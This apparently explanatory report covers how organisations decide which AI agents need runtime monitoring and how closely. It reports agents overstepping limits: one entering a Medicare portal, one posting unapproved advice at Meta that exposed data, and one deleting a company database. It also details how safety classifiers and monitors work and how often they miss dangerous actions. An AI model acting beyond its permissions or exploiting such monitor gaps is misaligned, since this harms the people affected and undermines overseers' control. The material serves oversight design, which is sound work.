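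OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for the company's own research. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. It now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, when it concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

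OpenAI's rule therefore depends on the model's capability as well as its tools. Write access, external reach and autonomy don't directly measure capability, but capability affects all three, because a model that is better at hacking can do more with the same tools. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was only supposed to look up spending figures, and a weaker model might have failed to find them.

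For an ordinary business, "any tool" is a crude rule. It covers an agent that can only use a calculator but misses a companion chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers. It can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a business that monitored 200 harmless agents would pay for as much extra computing as 40 more agents would use, plus the time staff spent on alerts.

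### Tiers

Tiers let an operator set stricter requirements for riskier systems. Stanford University has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the requirements of the one below. The Moderate tier adds regular monitoring, accuracy testing and a way to pass problems to a person. The High tier adds human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested off-switch.

Staff also put each system into one of three deployment categories, based on whose credentials it uses and who receives its output. An individual agent works for one person under that person's credentials. An internal workflow agent uses a department's credentials, often with extra privileges, and needs tightly limited permissions, a sandbox, human review and detailed logs. External-facing agents deal with people outside the university and are the only category that explicitly requires continuous monitoring.

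The categories correct a weakness of the tiers, which mostly concern data and actions and can overlook a system's audience.

However, the tiers overlap because a system belongs in a tier if it meets "any of the following" conditions. An agent that handles only low-risk data qualifies as Low, but if it can permanently delete that data, it also qualifies as High. The table has no rule for choosing between them. An operator who uses the table should assign the highest tier with a matching condition. Otherwise, one low-risk feature could put a system with a dangerous capability in the Low tier.

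Tiers can also combine criteria that vary independently. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by how much autonomy an organisation is willing to answer for, and in its ranking reversibility falls as autonomy rises. That is often true in practice, but an agent that works all night on a disposable copy of a database is highly autonomous, and no one needs to undo anything it does.

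A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4, and argues that a T4 agent with a tested way of stopping safely may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. To reach T2, an agent needs an approval log showing that people's approvals are substantive, and turning on an approval setting is not enough. This rule would catch rubber-stamping, which most schemes miss.

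### A matrix

A matrix should give each property its own axis. In November 2025, AWS published *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which distinguishes agency (the range of actions a system may take) from autonomy (how freely it acts without human intervention). It defines four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | Agency and autonomy | What the calendar agent does |
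|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | None | Finds times when both people are free, and the user books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Limited | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves |
| 3. Supervised agency | High | Chooses a time and books it after one request |
| 4. Full agency | Full | Reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books it without a request |

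*A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI for public sector*, a later guide from AWS, gives a test for separating Scope 2 from Scope 3. If the system can change anything without a person approving that specific action, it belongs in Scope 3 or higher. Most operators could apply this test in a few minutes. But it puts an agent that edits a scratch file in the same scope as one that pays invoices, and it leaves an agent in Scope 2 even if its user approves every action without reading it.

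The four scopes in the AWS matrix also form a single scale. AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but in its table agency and autonomy always increase together.

Huang (2025) objects to this in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. He argues that AWS has merged what an agent can do to data with how independently it works. He also rejects the label "no agency" for read-only agents, because they still choose which data to open and how to combine it.

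Huang's best example is a fraud-detection agent that searches a company's payments around the clock. It can flag a suspicious payment but can't block it. The agent is read-only, like a Scope 1 system, but it starts its own investigations, like a Scope 4 system, so it fits neither. He proposes limiting it to 100,000 queries an hour and raising an alert if it opens more than 50,000 customer records in one session. An operator who had put the agent in Scope 1 might have set no such limits.

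Huang instead proposes a nine-cell grid that combines three types of access (read-only, write-only, and read and write) with three levels of independence. The grid handles the fraud agent well. Its "write-only" row is less convincing, because his example, an agent that manages server settings, uses performance data and configuration files that it presumably has to read. The grid also has no axis for external reach or reversibility, so an agent that saves drafts and one that emails every customer can end up in the same cell.

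### A score

An operator with a hundred agents may want one number for each, so that she can review the riskiest first. Huang gets one by scoring each axis of his grid from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two scores. The fraud agent scores 1 for read-only access and 3 for high independence, so its product is 3. An agent that can read and write but needs approval for most actions scores 3 for access and 1 for independence, which also gives 3. Huang's advice for both is enhanced monitoring, but the fraud agent needs someone to watch what it reads, while the other needs someone to check that the approvals are real.

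Huang's scores contradict his own judgement. He writes that the fraud agent is "inherently lower risk" than a write-only agent that needs human approval, but his formula gives the fraud agent the higher score. The write-only agent scores 2, which calls for standard controls. The formula multiplies the numbers as if they were measured quantities, but they only show the order of the levels.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses more detailed inputs for financial firms. It rates impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, and adds a weighted measure of the agent's tools. The highest impact rating goes to an agent that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirmation. But the lack of confirmation also raises the autonomy rating, so the scheme counts it twice. The tool measure is capped, so adding a payment tool to an agent already at the cap doesn't change that part of the score.

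*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has twelve dimensions, including some that simpler schemes leave out, such as whether an agent controls other agents and whether small harms can accumulate. More dimensions give a fuller description, but adding up the ratings can hide the one that matters. Suppose a company rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and adds up the ratings. An agent that gets a 3 because its actions are irreversible, and a 1 on everything else, totals 14. An agent with a 2 on four dimensions and a 1 on the rest totals 16 and appears riskier.

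Scores are more useful for deciding which system to review first than for deciding whether a system needs monitoring. An operator who does use a cut-off score should let some answers, such as "irreversible", override the total.

### Three factors without a formula

Partnership on AI's September 2025 framework uses three factors but no formula. The need for real-time failure detection rises with the stakes of an agent's actions, how hard they are to reverse, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent has unconstrained affordances if it chooses and combines its own tools, plans at length or remembers things between sessions. Its affordances are constrained if it has a fixed set of tools and a fixed workflow.

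Keeping stakes and reversibility separate is useful because a coding agent may work on critical software, which raises the stakes, but in a test environment, where its mistakes are reversible.

The framework leaves the operator to decide what to do when the factors conflict. It also has no separate factor for external reach. It lists "sends communications" as an example of an irreversible action, but counts actions taken through another company's software as reversible if that company allows them to be undone. Its listed examples don't include how often a person checks the agent, although it focuses on agents that act autonomously over several steps.

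### Six systems under two schemes

Suppose a university with a hospital runs six AI systems. The table classifies them under both organisations' published criteria. If a system matches more than one Stanford tier, the table lists the highest. These classifications are interpretations, and neither organisation has endorsed them.

| System | Partnership on AI | Stanford University |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-less chatbot that helps staff with general writing | Low stakes, no actions to reverse, constrained | Low, individual |
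| Web-search assistant that summarises public pages for staff | Low stakes, no listed irreversible action, constrained | Low, individual |
| Read-only assistant that searches patient records | High stakes, no listed irreversible action, constrained | High, internal workflow |
| Email assistant that reads one employee's inbox and sends replies | High stakes, irreversible, constrained unless it has lasting memory or chooses its own tools | High, individual or external-facing |
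| Coding agent confined to a repository of non-critical code | Low stakes, reversible, unconstrained | Low, individual |
| Refund agent that deals with students and repays course fees through a payment service | High stakes, irreversible, constrained | High, external-facing |

The schemes disagree most about the patient-records assistant. Under Partnership on AI's framework, it has high stakes because it handles sensitive data and may affect patients' health. But the listed irreversible actions are payments, deletions and messages, which don't include showing a diagnosis to the wrong person. An operator who counted factors would find one high and two low, and might conclude that the assistant needs little monitoring.

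Stanford's wording could put the same assistant in any of the three tiers. It is read-only, which fits Low. Its summaries of health data inform decisions, which fits Moderate. It also handles protected health information, which fits High on a cautious reading. High is the better choice, since a disclosed diagnosis can't be made private again. But Stanford explicitly requires only "regular monitoring" for internal systems in that tier, and a monthly check could find unauthorized access to a patient's record weeks after it happened, when finding it would do little for the patient.

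Both schemes treat the email assistant as high risk, but Stanford's categories leave unclear how to monitor it. It uses one employee's credentials, so it looks like an individual agent, for which the main controls are an acceptable-use policy, training and a list of approved tools. But it also looks external-facing, and so in need of continuous monitoring, because its replies go to other people, possibly outside the university. Its category should depend on who receives its emails, because the recipients bear the consequences of a bad one. Stanford's advice on approvals supports this, since it requires a person to approve external communications.

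Partnership on AI and Stanford disagree about how much the coding agent's freedom matters when its mistakes are easy to undo. Partnership on AI would flag the agent because it chooses its own commands and plans several steps ahead. The agent meets Stanford's condition for Low because its work is easily reversible, and Stanford's conditions for High mention autonomy only when an agent works across the university's main record systems. The Low rating is reasonable if the agent really is confined, but badly wrong if it has a stray token like the one PocketOS's agent found. In that case, Partnership on AI's broader warning would be more useful.

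Both schemes classify the refund agent as high risk, although it is debatable under Partnership on AI's examples whether a refund is reversible. Financial transactions count as irreversible, but a refund also goes through an outside service that may let someone cancel it. The university shouldn't rely on cancellation unless it has tested how long it has to cancel and who must agree. Neither scheme has a tier or factor for payment size, so a £5 refund and a £5,000 refund get the same classification.

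The chatbot is low risk under both schemes, but Partnership on AI's framework is about agents, so it offers little guidance if someone turns the chatbot into a counselling service. Under Stanford's scheme, offering it to the public would at least move it into the external-facing category.

Both schemes give the same answer for the web-search assistant, but that answer could be wrong because they count searching as harmless reading. If an employee gives the assistant a confidential document to compare with public sources, its searches could leak part of the document.

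### Whether fixed tiers can keep up with changing systems

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that fixed tiers fail because AI systems change after they are classified. Developers update models, users find new purposes for them, and agents begin to work together. Sometimes only the way people use the software changes. A bank might classify a credit-scoring tool as "decision support" because its staff make the decisions, but if they come to accept nearly every recommendation, the tool in effect decides who gets a loan.

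Engin and Hand would measure three things continuously: how much authority a system has over decisions, how independently it works, and who is accountable for the results. Regulators or operators would then set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence accumulates. Engin and Hand compare this to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and divide into categories at 25 and 30. The categories are useful, and everyone can still see the measurements behind them.

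For example, a hospital could track how often doctors override a diagnostic tool. If the rate falls from 20% to 1%, doctors may be deferring to the tool even though nobody formally gave it that authority. However, the rate would also fall if the tool became more accurate.

The main defense of simple tiers is that people actually use them. Stanford starts every deployment, including those in the High tier, with a self-service checklist because it didn't want its review process to become a bottleneck. AWS tells readers they can apply its four scopes to their own systems this week. Neither reports how many systems staff classify or how often they do it correctly, so the claim is plausible but largely untested. But simple tiers clearly take less work to maintain. A company with 40 agents would have to keep 40 tier labels up to date, compared with 480 ratings under a scheme with twelve dimensions.

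Engin and Hand accept part of this reply. They write that categories remain essential for decisions, that changing rules too quickly causes confusion, and that measuring their three dimensions reliably still needs extensive research. Their article is theoretical and includes no test of whether their approach works better.

Their criticism applies most strongly to a tier that an operator assigns once and never reviews. The operator can avoid much of the problem by recording the reasons for each tier and reassessing the system when one of those reasons no longer holds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly records six other properties alongside the autonomy tier, including how sensitive the data is, whether actions can be reversed and how many people they affect.

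### A decision procedure

The operator should start by listing every AI system in use, including those without tools. AWS recommends the same first step and says most organisations find systems they have never formally classified. The operator should also decide in advance what counts as serious harm. For financial harm, a practical limit is the largest loss the operator would accept discovering a week later.

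She can then answer these questions for each system, based on what it can actually do:

1. Could its text seriously harm someone, or could users enter information that must stay private? If so, monitor the conversations or what users enter. If the system has no tools and no other software acts on its text, stop here.
2. Can it read anything that would cause serious harm if it reached the wrong person? If so, monitor what it reads and for whom.
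3. Could it make a serious change that the operator couldn't quickly undo without outside help? If so, monitor its changes.
4. Could it send private information outside the trust boundary, or do something there that would seriously affect others? If so, monitor what leaves. If it also breaks Meta's Rule of Two, redesign it or have someone supervise it.
5. How much harm could it do in the longest gap between real human checks? If many small mistakes could add up to serious harm, monitor the total as well as each action.
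6. Could a restriction remove the danger more cheaply than monitoring? If so, apply it, test that it works, and answer questions 2 to 5 again.

A system needs runtime monitoring if it poses a serious risk on any one of the three criteria, even if it poses little risk on the other two. If it poses no serious risk on any of them, the operator can keep a log and review it occasionally.

The fifth question is easiest to answer with a rough calculation. Suppose the university limits each refund to £50, and the agent can issue 300 in a night before anyone arrives at work. No single mistake would cost much, but a night of mistakes could cost £15,000. A total limit of £500 a night, set in the payment service where the agent can't change it, might make close monitoring of each refund unnecessary.

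Without that limit, the refund agent needs monitoring. The patient-records assistant also needs it because of what it can read, and the email assistant needs it because it can send outsiders private information in a message that nobody can retract.

The writing chatbot doesn't need monitoring if staff use it only for ordinary documents with nothing private in them. The web-search assistant doesn't either, as long as its only tool is a search service and it never has private material in the same session. The coding agent can also work without a runtime monitor if someone has tested its confinement, the repository is backed up elsewhere, and a person reviews its changes before anyone uses them. All three conclusions depend on conditions that someone could quickly change.

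### When to repeat the procedure

Stanford requires staff to update a system's classification "as capabilities change". To apply this rule, staff have to know which changes count. An operator should go through the questions again when any of six kinds of event occurs.

A new connector, which links an agent to another service, can complete the lethal trifecta. The web-search assistant, for example, would have all three capabilities once someone connected it to a shared drive of private staff files. The operator therefore has to reassess the whole system, not just the connector, whenever one is added.

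Wider credentials are easier to miss because the agent's own settings may not change. An administrator might give a whole department access to the payroll system and forget that an agent uses one of the department's accounts. Whoever manages accounts should therefore have a list of the agents that use them.

A new model can change the risk even if the tools stay the same. OpenAI added its monitoring requirement for Astra because of what the model might be able to do. An operator who relies on an outside provider should record which model version she assessed and find out whether the provider can replace it without asking her. If the replacement is better at finding software weaknesses, she should also repeat any test of the agent's confinement.

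The operator should also reassess an agent when it starts delegating to other agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agents that take on parts of a task may have their own memories, credentials and hidden prompts. Suppose the refund agent starts using a research agent to check students' claims online. The refund agent still has no web access, but it now receives text from strangers' websites through the research agent. Gradient Institute (2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so the operator should assess the two as one system with their combined permissions.

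Adding memory can connect sessions that the operator assessed separately, because a hidden instruction saved in one can resurface in another. AWS recommends read-only access to stored memory for agents in its two lowest scopes, and expiry rules for all agents' memories. If an agent can write lasting notes, the operator should answer the fourth question as if all the sessions that share those notes were one.

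Finally, an incident or near miss shows that an earlier answer may have been wrong. AWS suggests automatically reducing an agent's autonomy when a monitor detects a security problem, for instance by requiring more approvals or switching the agent off while people investigate. Huang adds that staff should find the cause, test the agent with its reduced permissions and get approval from security leaders before restoring the old ones. An incident at another organisation can be enough to justify a check. After PocketOS lost its database, any company with a Railway token had good reason to find out what its token could delete.

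## How closely to watch, and which actions

An operator who knows that a system needs monitoring still has to decide which of its actions to check and how soon. The answer may differ between actions by the same agent. The business owner could ignore her agent's searches, review its merges every evening and hold each deletion until it passes a check.

### Five levels of monitoring

| Level | When the check happens | What it can do about a harmful action |
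|---|---|---|
| Logs only | When someone has a reason to look | Help explain it |
| Sampled review | Hours or days later, for some sessions | Reveal mistakes that recur |
| Review of every session | After each session ends | Catch single mistakes and limit harm that is still growing |
| Blocking check on selected actions | Before the action runs | Stop it |
| Human approval | Before the action runs | Stop it, if the person reads the request |

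Sampling takes few resources, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that network engineers have long relied on it, for example by logging one data packet in a thousand. It works for common faults. If a fault affects one session in twenty, a reviewer who reads 60 random sessions has a 95% chance of seeing it. If it affects one session in 10,000, her chance is 0.6%, so sampling gives almost no protection against a rare disaster.

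An operator can also set the level of monitoring by how severe a problem is. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses four severity grades from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing. A critical one needs a person's review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures get periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones.

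They tried this on 220 runs of an early-stage auditing system, using synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules sent only 243 of 10,453 findings to people, which would save a lot of reading time. But those findings would have been little help in locating the planted errors, because the monitors couldn't tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the difference.

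### When a later review comes too late

Whether to use a blocking check or a later review depends on how long the harm takes to complete and how long a reviewer takes to respond. Her response time includes the wait before she looks, the time she needs to understand the problem, and the time to stop or undo it. If the harm is complete before she can respond, as in the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database, only a blocking check helps. If the owner's agent merges records but keeps the originals for 30 days, an evening review is soon enough.

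Some harms grow until someone responds. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information. For almost two hours, engineers could open sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

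A monitor that alerted someone within ten minutes could have prevented most of the exposure, but an engineer could still have copied the data before the alert, since copying a file can take seconds.

It is less obvious where a blocking check belonged. Srikumar and Nguyen say the agent exposed the data, but Meta says it only answered a question. A forum post is internal and easy to delete, so most schemes would rate it as low risk. A check could have held the post until the engineer approved it, but the engineer might also have missed the error. A check on changes to data access, whoever makes them, would have applied where the harm began. If an operator can attach a blocking check to the dangerous operation itself, the check will also cover people who act on an agent's bad advice.

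Blocking checks slow an agent down and sometimes stop harmless work, so an operator has to be selective about where she puts them.

### How auto mode selects actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts individual actions much as the three criteria sort whole systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the order in which it sorts them.

Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without a check, and so do commands that match a user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

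Claude can also edit files inside the project without a check. These edits require write access, but the user can review and undo them through version control. Checking each one would slow down the most routine part of the work.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that must clear the action before it runs. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations outside the project, and delegation to another agent. Delegation needs a check because the receiving agent treats the instruction as if a user had given it, so if Claude delegated something the user never wanted, the task would look authorised from then on. The classifier examines the task when Claude hands it over, each action the receiving agent takes, and the whole record when the work comes back.

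Both exemptions have since narrowed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code prompts the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside its working folders, and edits to certain protected files go to the classifier.

A code edit that can be undone can also be dangerous once the code runs. Suppose Claude changes a deployment script so that it sends a password to an outside server. Restoring the old script prevents the leak only if nobody has run the new one. The classifier now checks for such changes when Claude commits or pushes them.

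### How the classifier reaches a verdict

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter would block the action, the same model reasons through the case before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the filter and run, so the slower second stage handles only a small share of them.

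The model compares each action with more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example, by disabling logs), crossing the trust boundary, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The model then checks whether the user authorised the action. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on her own machine.

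The classifier makes this judgement from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action, and removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also received the removed material. A separate probe scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempted prompt injection.

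Without the results, the classifier can't check whether an action is factually right, so it would probably allow the merge of the two Smiths if the owner had authorised merges.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, reaching either limit ended an unattended run. Now Claude keeps working, but the blocked action doesn't run. Operators who want repeated blocks to end an overnight job have to set that up themselves.

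If the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Any blocking check needs a rule for this case, because a check that lets actions through when it fails offers no protection until it is working again.

A user can also set limits by telling Claude, for example, not to push code. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it, but it rereads the limit from the conversation each time. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose the message that set the limit, so a limit that matters should be in a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

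### How often the classifier is wrong

A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Anthropic measured both in March.

| Test | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
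| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, at the cost of missing more dangerous actions.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary use, because those actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. It is based on 9 misses out of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be easier to catch than overreach in ordinary use, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and leaves out those nobody noticed.

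In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

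Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step back for people who carefully review every action. Few people seem to review actions that carefully, judging by how rarely Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

In later tests, which Anthropic reported in August, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its environment. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks, so the change probably helped with attacks in general. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

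Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison is valuable because it uses real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. It also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if harm were just as common.

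Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider, except for organisations with the HIPAA configuration. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three plans the following week. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. The March error rates are for Sonnet 4.6, an older model with fewer rules.

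Auto mode also makes the agent more autonomous, because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Users who switch to it get an automated check but have fewer occasions to look at the work themselves. Anthropic advises against using it to replace review of sensitive operations.

### OpenAI's review after each session

OpenAI chose to monitor its own staff's coding agents broadly and review each session after it ends. In March 2026, it said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the sessions and sends serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

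The reviewing model receives everything the agent read and did, plus the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic's classifier never receives. Anthropic considers the two kinds of check complementary. Checking actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent's reasoning hides the command's purpose, and checking reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

A review after the session may be soon enough for code in a repository, but the delay can be much longer than 30 minutes. If an agent does something dangerous at the start of a four-hour session, the review doesn't begin until about four hours later.

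Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions, according to IT Brief UK. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those were deliberate internal tests. That averages about seven a day, which a small team can read properly.

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. This is reassuring but not a demanding test, because a monitor is most needed for incidents that employees don't notice.

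The missing 0.1% could also be a large number of sessions. If OpenAI ran 20 million sessions and the percentage applied to sessions, 20,000 would have gone unmonitored. OpenAI says the gap comes mainly from custom and local setups, so the unmonitored share isn't a random sample, and an agent in one of those setups might never be reviewed.

The 99.9% figure covers only internal coding. The system was already in place in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the Medicare portal and nobody stopped it. Operators should check which activities a coverage figure includes.

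### How many alerts to expect

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are dangerous. If Anthropic's March error rates applied, the numbers would be:

- Dangerous calls caught: 10 × 83% = 8.3
- Dangerous calls missed: 10 × 17% = 1.7
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.4% = about 400

On a typical day, the monitor would catch about 8 dangerous calls, miss about 2 and raise 400 false alarms. Only about one alert in 49 would be genuine, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.6% of harmless calls, because harmless calls far outnumber dangerous ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take 34 hours, which is more than four full-time reviewers could do. Seeing so many false alarms would also be likely to make the reviewers careless. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical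 ones.

The fast filter alone would catch roughly one more dangerous call a day, but it would also raise about 8,500 false alarms, and no company would pay people to read that many alerts.

Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning each block to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm then leads to one retry and takes no human time. This works only if the agent has a safe alternative and the block reliably stops the action. A company that sent every alert to a person would need a much lower false-alarm rate or far fewer actions under review.

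False alarms also add up within a session. If each check has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 33% in a session with 100 checks and 10% in a session with 26. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce the same percentage, so an operator should look at what the monitor blocked before treating a high number of blocks as a success.

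### What monitoring costs

Early figures suggested that checking everything a model writes would take a lot of extra computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate Anthropic models that screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model.

Anthropic then divided the work into two stages, as it did in auto mode. A small probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation, and a larger classifier examines only the conversations that the probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the earlier one did and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The earlier system added 23.7%, so the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

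Probes save computation because the main model has already done most of what they need. In earlier research, Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. A business that rents a model through an API depends on the developer to run such a probe.

These classifiers screen conversations, and checking tool calls may cost more. An operator of agents might expect a figure closer to the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimates for monitoring its own models. Anthropic stopped charging for auto mode's checks on four plans in August, but separate classifier requests still count towards usage on Enterprise and API accounts.

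Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a much cheaper kind of monitor. It uses telemetry, which here means measurements such as which tool the agent called, how long the call took, whether it returned an error and how the text changed. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements, then adds up how surprising each new step is:

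S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t, and k is a small allowance for normal variation. The total S returns to zero while the agent behaves as usual and climbs when its steps keep departing from that pattern. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold set from healthy runs. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

In a comparison on real runs, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that such a monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. The paper's headline result is that the monitor caught 71% of failures when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. An abstract on Hugging Face presents that figure alongside 2,823 agent runs, but the full paper shows that it came from simulated measurements with no language model involved. Dubey says no claim about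 deployment rests on that simulation.

Dubey's monitor also needs fresh training data for each deployment. When Dubey trained it on one model's runs and used it on another's, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Most failures it catches are malfunctions, such as an agent repeating itself or a series of tool errors. On a set of safe and unsafe runs that other researchers compiled, it flagged 31% of the unsafe ones. A monitor like this could help an operator find broken runs cheaply, but it can't replace a check on dangerous actions.

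An operator might combine the two by running the lightweight monitor on every step and calling a language model only when it raises an alarm. In Dubey's simulation, this took only 6% to 8% of the model calls needed to check every step. If the language model caught 90% of failures, the combination would keep 82% of the detections. But when Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught only 55% of failures, and the combination kept 43% of the detections. A newer model might well do better, but an operator should measure its detection rate before relying on it.

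Simple exact checks did best on the same real runs. One recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another confirmed that it had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey wrote them after studying failures in those runs, so a fairer test is the 120 later runs, where they caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. The checks work only for tasks with a known structure, and they show whether the agent did the task correctly, not whether its actions were safe.

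### Choosing a level for each action

The owner can now choose a monitoring level for each of her agent's actions, based mainly on how much time she has before the harm is complete.

| Action | When the harm is complete | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | No change to undo | Log it and sample |
| Merge two records and keep the originals for 30 days | After 30 days | Review every session that evening |
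| Delete a record permanently | At once | Blocking check |
| Email one customer to ask for a phone number | At once, but minor | Blocking check on the recipient, with a daily limit |
| Email every customer | At once, and hard to put right | Human approval |

She would see perhaps one approval request a month, so she would have a good chance of reading it properly. Changing how an action works can also reduce the monitoring it needs. For example, if her database kept deleted records for 30 days, she could move deletions from the blocking check to the evening review.

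The merge of the two Smiths would still be easy to miss in an evening review of 200 merges. If her records include dates of birth, she could add an exact check that blocks the merge of two people whose dates differ. This would stop the Smith merge before it ran, with almost no extra work.

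## How law and official guidance draw the line

Official rules mostly use one of two tests to decide which AI systems need oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a system by its intended use. Newer guidance on agents, from Singapore and a group of national security agencies, focuses on what a system can do. The two tests can give opposite results. Under the AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it has no tools, while a coding agent that could delete its company's database usually isn't.

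### How a system becomes high-risk under the AI Act

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers AI in physical products. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I (such as those for toys and lifts) and that an outside body must assess before sale.

The second route depends on Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

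A listed system can still avoid the high-risk category if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence anyone's decision. The Act's introductory text lists detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as one such task. But a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

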